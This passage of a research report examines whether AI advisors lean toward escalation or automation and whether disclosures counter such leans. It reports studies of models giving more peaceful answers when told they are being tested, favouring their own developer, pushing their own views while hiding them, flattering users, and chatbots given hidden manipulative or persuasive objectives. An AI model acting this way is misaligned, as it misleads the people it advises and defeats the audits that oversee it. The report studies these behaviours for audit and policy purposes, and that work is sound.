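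Models also give more peaceful answers when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for every model. An auditor could not correct for this by adding 13 points back, because the factors that most influenced the answers changed too. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence but for only eight with it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for the other 12. Models can also recognise tests without being told, so an audit of crisis advice may make them look more peaceful than they are in use.

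### Playing a leader and advising one

In most of these experiments the model plays a leader, including the games by Rivera and colleagues, Payne, and Elbaum and Panter, the war ratings and the Greenland dispute. A model in that role may imitate leaders from the thrillers and history books it was trained on. A model that gives advice serves a principal, and it can set out several options, attach warnings or ask for more information. Rivera and colleagues thought that governments were more likely to use AI for advice than to let it act. But they warned that a conflict involves so much complex information that officials might come to rely on the AI and carry out its proposals with little thought.

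An advisor may also react to what its principal already wants. In an experiment in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised on business investments, where "escalation" means committing more to a project. The model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 cases, but its answer depended heavily on which plan a vice-president had already proposed. A model playing the leader has no such proposal to react to. Nobody seems to have tested current models as both leader and advisor in the same international crisis, so the results for leaders may overstate or understate how hawkish the models' advice would be.

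*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an audit of advice. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models recommended a course of action to a named state, answering each prompt five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

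The researchers also put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, as in an audit study. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. The models' inconsistency between runs is harder to defend. In five runs of each crisis prompt, they gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so the advice a ministry got from asking once would depend partly on chance.

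Touchent also gave the model the role of advisor, but the model still had to pick one move in a game and could not question the goal. Neither study let an official argue with the advice.

### What the right level would be

Escalation is sometimes the right advice, because threats sometimes deter attacks and a country whose advisor always recommended concessions would be easy to bully. None of these studies establishes how much escalation its scenarios warranted. Jensen and colleagues did not provide correct answers or collect answers from people, partly because experts disagree so sharply.

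*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Three older OpenAI models then simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-3.5 also chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often than the other two did, so a model can match experts on most actions and still differ from them on whether to use force.

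The experiment has other limits as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, and they asked the models to imitate a team of experts rather than give their own advice. The imitation was also crude, since describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the simulated teams did.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of MBA students. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on. The students were not experts, so some of the disagreement may reflect better choices by the models.

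Even if a model's advice matched that of human experts exactly, it could still be unsound, because the model might share human hawkish biases. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) draws on three experiments about these biases in people, in which neither group discussion nor consulting advisers significantly reduced the bias.

Comparing a chatbot with human experts can still help a ministry answer the narrower question of whether its advice would become more escalatory if the chatbot replaced some of its staff. The experts should be the kind of people the chatbot would replace, and they should have the same briefing and role as the chatbot.

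### The missing audit of AI races

No published audit appears to have tested what chatbots recommend to a company or government in a race to develop AI, such as accelerating, matching the rival or seeking a mutual limit. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar race, in which seven models played companies that chose each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, the models chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for human players. But the models were playing companies rather than advising them, and they could not propose a limit. It is also uncertain how well models follow such a game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers checked closely, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

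Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions are closer in one respect, because the models advised a state on whether to cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM advised against cooperating in 72% of answers and ERNIE in about 41%. Restraint in a crisis did not predict support for arms control. Claude, among the least forceful models in crises, rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The original prompts allowed only "yes" or "no", which excluded much of the advice the models would have given. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

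An auditor could test whether a model leans toward racing in AI by writing 200 cases in which a company's board or a ministry learns that a rival is about to pull ahead. Each case would have two versions, one about AI and one about another technology, such as a new class of drugs. The costs, accident risks and size of the rival's lead would be the same in both. The model would give open-ended answers, and coders who did not know which technology was involved would sort them into "accelerate", "match", "keep the current pace", "seek a mutual limit" and "other", and record any conditions attached to the advice. If the model recommended accelerating or matching more often in the AI versions, that would be evidence of such a lean.

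The audit would also need cases with a defensible answer, to catch a model that urged everyone to race in every industry. Advice to accelerate is hard to justify if inspectors can confirm that the rival has stopped and speeding up risks a serious accident. It is also hard to justify advising a unilateral stop if the rival has broken its last two agreements and nobody can inspect its laboratories. In between, the auditor could vary how easily each side could check that the other was keeping to a limit. If the advisor didn't recommend a limit more often when checking was easy, it probably wouldn't be weighing that option seriously.

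To test for a conflict of interest, some cases should mention that going faster would mean buying more from the chatbot's developer. The auditor should also vary the deadline and the language, and ask the model to answer each case both as an advisor and as the person in charge. Presenting each case from the rival's side as well would show whether the model urges both sides to speed up, which matters because rivals may consult the same model. With two technologies, two roles, two sides and five runs of each prompt, the 200 cases would produce 8,000 answers, about 2% of the number Jensen and colleagues collected. Recruiting executives and arms-control negotiators to answer the same cases would be the main expense.

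## Disclosing financial interests: the record with human advisors

Disclosure is much cheaper than an audit. The developer of the insurer's chatbot could add a line to every recommendation stating that the developer also sells AI agents, and let the managers decide how much to trust the advice. Legislators and professional bodies favour this remedy for human advisors, partly because it bans nothing. Researchers have tested it for two decades, in laboratories and in real markets, and it has often done less than its supporters hoped.

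In theory, a recipient who knows about a conflict discounts the advice. Suppose an advisor believes something is worth *v* but exaggerates by *s*, and the recipient, suspecting this, takes off *d*. Her estimate is then *v* + *s* − *d*. Disclosure should raise *d* until it roughly matches *s*. This requires the recipient to know how much the conflict distorts the advice and correct for it, and *s* to stay the same once the advisor knows the recipient is wary.

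### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested these assumptions with jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, they assigned 147 students to be advisors or estimators. Advisors could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each advisor wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The six jars held an average of $18.16.

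Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisors were paid on the same terms, so they had no conflict. The others earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In some sessions the researchers disclosed this incentive in large bold type under the advice, and in others they did not tell the estimators about it. They also paid every advisor for an accurate private guess, so they could compare each advisor's belief with her advice.

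| Advisor's pay depends on | Average advice | Advice minus advisor's private guess | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

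Conflicted advisors exaggerated about twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but estimators subtracted only about $2.70 more than they did without disclosure. Their estimates therefore rose by $1.33, although that rise could be due to chance. Their errors also increased, and that increase was statistically significant. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisors earned more, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

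People tend to underestimate the value of a jar of coins, which complicates the result. Even the advisors without a conflict privately guessed only $15.62 on average. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved estimators closer to the true value, and discounting it could move them further from it.

Cain and his colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which estimators judged the sale prices of four houses and advisors had a fairly good idea of those prices. Each advisor kept the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advice averaged about $204,500 from advisors without a conflict, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which tended to make them more accurate. But disclosure affected payoffs much as it had in the coin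 experiment, because the advice had become so much worse.

Part of the difficulty is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates move towards any number they have just seen. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion was random and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers moved towards the suggestion, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a chatbot estimates that AI agents will settle 95% of claims correctly, managers who know that its developer sells such agents may still start from 95% when making their own estimate.

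### Why advisors exaggerated more

Cain offers two explanations for the worse advice. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the advisor raises her suggestion to offset the discount she expects. An advisor who wants an estimate of $20 and expects the estimator to take off $3 will suggest $23. If she predicts the discount correctly, his estimate will be about what it would have been without disclosure.

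The other mechanism is *moral licensing*. Most advisors care somewhat about the people they advise, and guilt limits how far they exaggerate. Once the recipient has been warned, exaggerating can feel fair. Disclosure can therefore leave him worse off, because it weakens the guilt that had been protecting him. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both mechanisms. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) summarises one of the findings as being that people considered biased advice less wrong when the advisor had disclosed the conflict.

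### Following advice one distrusts

Disclosure can also change what recipients do for reasons other than the information it gives them. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people at a research truck in Pittsburgh. Half of them read an advisor's recommendation and then chose between two lotteries while the advisor watched. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. But advisors with a conflict of interest got to play a lottery themselves only if the chooser picked B.

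When these advisors kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the advisors disclosed it. The advisors recommended that lottery at fairly similar rates in both cases (77% and 88%), so most of the change came from the choosers. They could see both lists of prizes and reported trusting the advice less after disclosure, but they also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing. A disclosure meant as a warning can sound like a request, and Sah and her colleagues compare its effect to the pressure people feel when a beggar asks them for money.

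Across six experiments, the pressure to follow the advice eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, or when the advisor and the person being advised did not both know that the latter had seen it. It also eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Requiring advisors to disclose their interests face to face may therefore be worse than requiring the same information to be sent by post.

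### Sanctions, reputation and professional norms

The coin-jar advisors had little to lose by exaggerating. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave advisors more to lose in an experiment with 202 students. Advisors earned no bonus if the investor chose not to invest. In some sessions, investors could also pay 10 points to have the advisor fined 25 points if the advice proved bad.

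Unbiased advice in this game was 38. Advisors missed it by 20 points on average when they did not have to disclose their incentives, whether or not they risked a fine. With disclosure alone they missed by 15, which was not a significant improvement. With both disclosure and the risk of a fine, they missed by 10. Only 15% of investors in that group chose to use the fine if eligible, so most of the effect of the fine seems to have come from the threat rather than its use. Investors still corrected far too little for the remaining bias.

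Other experiments also favour disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe work by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisors could build a reputation. They also describe experiments by Sah suggesting that disclosure reminds doctors of a professional norm of putting patients first.

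Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors a narrow range for the true value, and feedback often revealed that an advisor had gone outside it. Church and Kuang's experiment always fined bad advice, which they acknowledged as a limitation. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisors knew which option was better while the financial advisors had room for doubt, so the difference between the two groups may not have come from medical norms. A real doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely believe her patients need them, and neither she nor they can easily find out that she is wrong.

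Cain has a stake in this dispute because his own experiments are being challenged. His objection also does not undermine Church and Kuang's finding that disclosure without fines did not make advisors worse, which they attribute to the investor's freedom to decline to invest. In the sessions without fines, 22% of investors put in nothing after disclosure, compared with none before it.

Deck and Tracy later gave advisors a reputation to protect but made the advisors' mistakes hard to identify. Advisors estimated the value of coins in photographs of two jars, A and B. They earned 50 cents if a client chose jar A, and 75 cents whenever a client picked them as advisor, partly on the basis of star ratings. Without disclosure, the advisors showed no detectable bias. With disclosure, they valued a jar 52 cents higher when they stood to earn money from a client choosing it. The effect is small and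 only marginally significant after allowing for repeated estimates by the same advisor. Still, it suggests that reputation protects clients less reliably when a biased guess looks like an honest mistake. Biased advice about automation is usually hard to tell from an honest mistake, because the managers never see how the department would have done under the other choice.

### Conflicts that advisors can refuse

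In most of these experiments the researchers imposed the conflict, but a real doctor can decline a drug company's dinner. Sah and Loewenstein compared imposed conflicts with avoidable ones in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisors knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled, while advisees saw only nine positions and earned money for an accurate estimate. When every advisor had to accept a payment scheme that rewarded high estimates, disclosure made the advice more biased, as before. The average advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

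Sah and Loewenstein then let advisors choose between that scheme and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted scheme, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. The average excess in their advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisors who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it and disclosed it did not exaggerate more than those who kept it hidden. The researchers suggest that advisors find it harder to feel entitled to exaggerate when they have chosen the conflict themselves.

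A third experiment, with university alumni as advisors, found a similar drop in the share accepting the conflict, from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, with 23% accepting it. But the researchers told advisees whenever an advisor had declined to disclose, whereas customers in a real market may not notice the omission.

### Insurance agents and doctors

Advisors can also avoid disclosure by changing what they recommend. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained auditors to life insurance agents in India. For most customers, the cheapest good choice was a savings account combined with term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. Agents mostly recommended policies that bundle insurance with savings and pay them much larger commissions.

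From July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commission on one such policy, which invested the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the policy's total charges, so the rule gave customers new information about the agent's interest, not the price. Agents recommended the policy to 80–90% of the auditors who asked about it before the change and to 40–65% afterwards. Anagol and colleagues estimate the fall at 19 to 25 percentage points. The agents switched to whole life insurance, another bundled policy with high commissions, which the rule did not cover. They were no more likely to recommend term insurance, so customers gained little or nothing.

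The visits before and after the rule differed in where they took place and in how many agents sold for the state insurer, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the drop was sudden, so a gradual change in the market is unlikely to explain it. The rule also had an obvious gap, and one covering every policy might have worked better. The published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), adds a survey of agents indicating that their limited knowledge of the products, which disclosing commissions would not fix, also contributed to the poor advice.

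American rules on drug-company payments work differently, because they make the payments public. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin's study of a 2009 Massachusetts law. They compared more than 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states, for two years before and after the law. Prescriptions of marketed brand-name drugs fell by about 4%, with no comparable rise in generics. But the doctors who received the largest payments, and who prescribed more of these drugs than average, did not change their prescribing significantly.

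Evidence on the payments themselves is less consistent. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) studied the national law that followed, using data from four large companies to compare eight states where disclosure was new with two that already required it. Meal payments fell and reached fewer doctors, but travel payments did not change significantly in the main analysis. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that surgeons received more payments after disclosure, mostly food and drink, but that the median payment was smaller. A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, describes the evidence on payments as mixed.

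Patients seem to have responded even less. Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study in which patients who were told about their doctors' industry ties were better informed, but the disclosure did not affect their trust or whether they kept their appointments. Where publishing these ties has helped, it was probably by making doctors and companies more careful.

### When the advisor is a model

The managers' side of the problem would change little if the advisor were a chatbot. Anchoring depends on the number they see, whoever supplies it. They might trust the chatbot more after disclosure, reasoning that a company that sells agents must understand them. Sah and colleagues note that patients sometimes take a doctor's disclosure as a sign of expertise. But the pressure to comply should be weaker, since the managers can decide in private and few people feel they owe a chatbot a favour, though it could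 return if the developer's sales representative attends the meeting.

A model earns nothing from its advice, and the case for moral licensing does not apply to it unless something in the model works like guilt. The model might still give less restrained advice after a disclosure, because it learned from text by people who speak more freely once they have given a warning. An auditor could test for this by comparing the model's advice in matched conversations, with and without a notice about its developer's sales. Strategic exaggeration could arise without any motive in the model. If the developer rewards answers that lead customers to buy agents, and the notice makes customers cautious, training will favour answers strong enough to overcome that caution.

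Moral licensing could also affect the developer's engineers, who may feel less need to correct a lean once customers have had a warning.

Disclosure is more promising where a developer has a conflict it could easily give up. A developer might stop taking referral fees from other software companies, or stop paying its chatbot team a bonus on sales of agents, if it otherwise had to publish the arrangement. It is unlikely to stop selling agents, which may be a large part of its business. A rule that covered only agents would also encourage the response seen in India, and the chatbot would recommend the developer's consultants or computing services instead. Fines or lost contracts could make disclosure more effective, and an audit could provide the evidence of bias that Cain and Banker say real clients lack.

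Financial disclosure does not address bias that has no financial motive. A developer with no AI agents to sell could truthfully report that it had no financial interest, even if its model favoured automation as strongly as any other. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiment, advisees trusted advisors more when the advisors disclosed that they had no conflict, so such a disclosure could lead the managers to rely more heavily on biased advice.

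## Disclosing how an AI advisor leans

A developer could disclose the lean itself instead of its financial interests. The insurer's managers would learn that the chatbot recommends automation more readily than the case warrants, and by how much, whether the cause was money, training or belief. This takes more work than disclosing financial interests, because somebody has to measure the lean and the managers then have to work out how far to discount a recommendation.

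### What a list of interests misses

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect its answers to practical questions. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Each developer has a stake in what investors think of it, so a list of the developer's interests would have given the user the same warning about all three.

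Claude models often noted a possible conflict of interest while working out this answer, but rarely acknowledged that their estimates were biased. So a user could have read an accurate statement of the conflict without learning that it had changed the estimate.

Some of the biases had no financial motive. When Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, most models' estimates depended on which answer would send the user's donation to a good cause. They caution that many of the biases are small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results are unsuitable for ranking developers.

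Models also promote their own views on questions that have no correct answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 such questions to six models in *Advising or Convincing?*, including 20 about how far to rely on AI. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a fresh conversation with no instruction to promote that side, a user leaned one way or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. The replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view of its own.

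Outsiders can also tilt advice without paying the developer. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that helps companies appear in those answers by placing tailored articles, reviews and forum posts where models are likely to find them. A firm that sells claims software could influence the chatbot this way, and the developer could truthfully report that it had received nothing. A disclosure of the chatbot's tendencies might also miss this influence if the test behind it ran without web search or before the posts appeared.

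### What the disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would give the direction and size of the lean, the kind of advice affected, the model version, and the test that produced the figures. For the chatbot in the worked audit, it might read: "In 200 pairs of business cases, version 3.2 of this model recommended handing over the work 62% of the time when the option was an AI system and 49% of the time when it was an equally good contractor. The difference is 13 points, with a margin of error of 7 points."

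The kind of advice matters in a disclosure because an AI advisor's lean can be strong in one field and weak in another. In every model that Pradhan and colleagues tested, the lean was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy. The model version also matters because audit results go out of date.

Whether a lean shows up can depend on the test. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the six models to argue for an assigned side, all six argued either side at nearly full strength and showed almost no sign of a lean. When a user asked for advice, the same models behaved very differently from one another. The usual industry test of political one-sidedness, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, asks models to argue assigned sides. A developer could therefore pass that test, report the result honestly, and still have a chatbot that steers its users.

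Their method also offers a way to state the size of a lean separately from *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favours the advisor's own side. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards that side and *b* the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (*a* + *b*)/2 and user's influence = (*a* − *b*)/2.

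Suppose a chatbot that favours automation scores +3 with a manager who wants to automate and +1 with one who doesn't. Its own influence is 2 and the user's is 1. A second chatbot that scores +3 and −3 has no influence of its own and tells both managers what they want to hear. On public policy, Grok 4.6 scored about 1.5 for its own influence and 1.4 for the user's, while the small model Ministral 14B scored 0.3 and 3.0. The managers would want both figures, because a flattering chatbot will also push a manager who already wants to automate towards automation. They would also need to know which side the chatbot takes, because neither figure shows it.

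A wrong disclosure may be worse than none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that correct labels for the source of advice helped people judge it slightly better, while incorrect labels distorted their judgment. The participants read short invented examples and made no real financial decisions, but a disclosed figure measured on last year's model could mislead the managers in a similar way.

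### Discounting a recommendation

Even an accurate figure takes some arithmetic to use. Suppose an advisor recommends delegation in 90% of the cases where delegating is right, and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. The managers start with no idea either way, so they put the chance that automating is right at 50%. Among 100 such decisions, delegating would be right in 50 and wrong in 50. The advisor would recommend it in 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, so it would be right in 45 of the 75 cases in which the advisor recommended it:

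P(right | "delegate") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The recommendation should raise the managers' confidence from 50% to only 60%. If they knew just the 90% figure, they might assume that the advisor recommends delegation in 10% of the cases where delegation is wrong. They would then expect 45 correct recommendations and 5 mistaken ones in 100 cases, so they would be 90% confident.

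The same advisor's advice against delegating deserves much more weight than its advice to delegate. It would advise against delegating in 5 of the cases where delegating is right and 20 of the cases where it is wrong, so when it does, the managers should be 80% confident that delegating is a mistake. If the disclosure led them to trust everything the advisor said a little less, they would discount its most informative answers for no reason.

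A matched-pair audit cannot supply the 90% and 60% figures, because it does not show which recommendations were right. Estimating them requires cases with known outcomes, such as past automation projects, which are scarce and come mostly from firms that went ahead. A developer may therefore be confident about which way its advisor leans but only able to guess how much to discount its advice.

Some evidence suggests that people discount advice without being told to. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's inclination than against it. Yet it moved people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they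 were with no chat. A more sycophantic version brought them together less.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the flattery they expect and extract the remaining information, so they are swayed only by more flattery than they are used to. If that is right, disclosure should help most with biases people don't anticipate, which probably include a lean towards automation. Regular chatbot users can notice flattery, but few managers see enough decisions about automation to notice a pattern.

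### Do warnings reduce influence?

Four experiments from 2026 tested whether telling people about an AI advisor makes them resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the label and a card about the chatbot's instructions. The card stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and would conceal this goal, identified the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

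Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and only 6.3 with the card. The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The card's effect appeared across all 60 policies, but the card combined the aim, the method and the concealment, so nobody knows which part mattered. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such cards.

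Disclosing sponsorship had a smaller effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers also warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked each of those books "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one.

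That difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the label may still have had some effect. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from roughly a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Most of the chatbot's influence clearly remained despite the label. Readers correctly guessed which books the chatbot had favoured only about a third of the time, counting those who noticed no bias as wrong.

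The chatbot's methods may explain why. It praised the sponsored books, but it also added caveats to the others or described them briefly and flatly, and these tactics predicted readers' choices better than the praise did. The label identified the sponsored books, but it did not change how the chatbot argued or alert readers that the chatbot was underselling the rest.

The third experiment comes closest to testing disclosure of a tendency. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation saying the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and others saw the same banner with an added sentence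 about the harm this can do. A third group learned only that the chatbot was an AI, which again made no detectable difference.

Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. Neither significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends. The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because the warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much (0.08 or 0.09). Willingness to make amends hardly changed, which is stronger evidence that the warnings failed.

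Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They recruited 488 people to ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful objective, such as nudging the user towards risky financial decisions. Half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM flagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a flagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

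Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's objective without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM still went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages, and their stated intention to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics.

The flags were accurate partly because the researchers could see which tactic and incentive the chatbot chose before each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier barely agreed with either. A real developer's chatbot would not announce its tactics, so the 78% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

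### Why some disclosures worked better

The results are easier to reconcile if a warning's effect depends on whether it shows people which way the advisor is pushing them on the question at hand. This is an interpretation, since none of the experiments varied how specific a warning was while keeping its subject the same. The card in the policy experiment named the exact position the chatbot would argue for, and DISARM pointed out the manipulative phrase. An AI label doesn't show which way the advisor leans. The sycophancy warning did, but it left people to decide whether they were wrong, and people judge that poorly in their own quarrels.

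The "Sponsored" label fits this account less well, because it identified the books the chatbot was promoting. Readers may have assumed that, as on a search page, it meant someone had paid for a prominent position, and not that the chatbot would talk down the alternatives. They also had little to lose by choosing a sponsored novel.

The content of a disclosure seems to have mattered more than its timing. The card, shown before the conversation, and DISARM's flags, shown during it, both worked, while the sycophancy banner stayed on screen throughout and had little effect. A flag beside a particular recommendation might still help someone who uses a chatbot all day and has forgotten the opening notice.

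None of the four experiments tested the case that concerns the insurer, a lean that comes from training. In the first three, the researchers instructed a model to persuade, promote or flatter, and in the fourth they planted an objective. A lean from training has no instructions to print on a card and no plan to draw flags from. Disclosing it may also provoke less resistance, because a notice that a model somewhat overrates AI doesn't accuse anyone. Participants who saw the card had learned that a campaign was hiding its purpose from them, and they wanted stronger penalties for it. Such a general notice is most like the sycophancy warning, so on present evidence it would probably lower the managers' opinion of the chatbot more than it would change their decision.

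A developer could show the notice only beside recommendations to delegate, with figures for the kind of work involved. Developers might also be able to detect a model's opinion as it answers. Pradhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the three models whose weights were public. On policy questions, Ministral almost always followed the user's opinion, but a classifier could identify the side Ministral itself had picked with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. The researchers conclude that models could disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, although the classifier may partly detect something else, such as a general change in the model's manner.

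Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models studied, already stated its own view in 42% of the replies that criticised the user's position. But replies that disclosed a view steered users no less than those that hid it. With this kind of disclosure, users still have to adjust for the model's leaning themselves.

Reducing an advisor's influence is also not always better. In the worked example, managers who ignored the advisor would stay at 50% when they should move to 60% if it advised delegating, or to 20% if it advised against it. The policy chatbot argued from evidence, so the card may have led some people to resist good arguments. A better experiment would give managers decisions with known outcomes and a model with a measured lean that nobody had planted, then test whether disclosing the lean brought their confidence closer to the truth.

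### What the rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosing this made no difference in two of the experiments. It can still help where people might mistake a machine for a person, but the managers already know they are consulting a chatbot.

Other rules require more information, but about payment and purpose. An EU regulation requires political advertisements to include the sponsor's name and, if they are targeted using personal data, an explanation of how the audience was selected. It does not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model for regulating persuasive AI than a label about identity. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects companies to label paid advertisements clearly. Wen and colleagues want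 policymakers to extend such rules to answers that rely on commercially influenced sources. They would use labels only where there is a clear sign of a commercial tie, such as a sponsorship tag in a web page, because labelling too much could discredit honest sources. Ibrahim and colleagues cite bills in California and New York as examples of growing interest in warning labels for chatbots.

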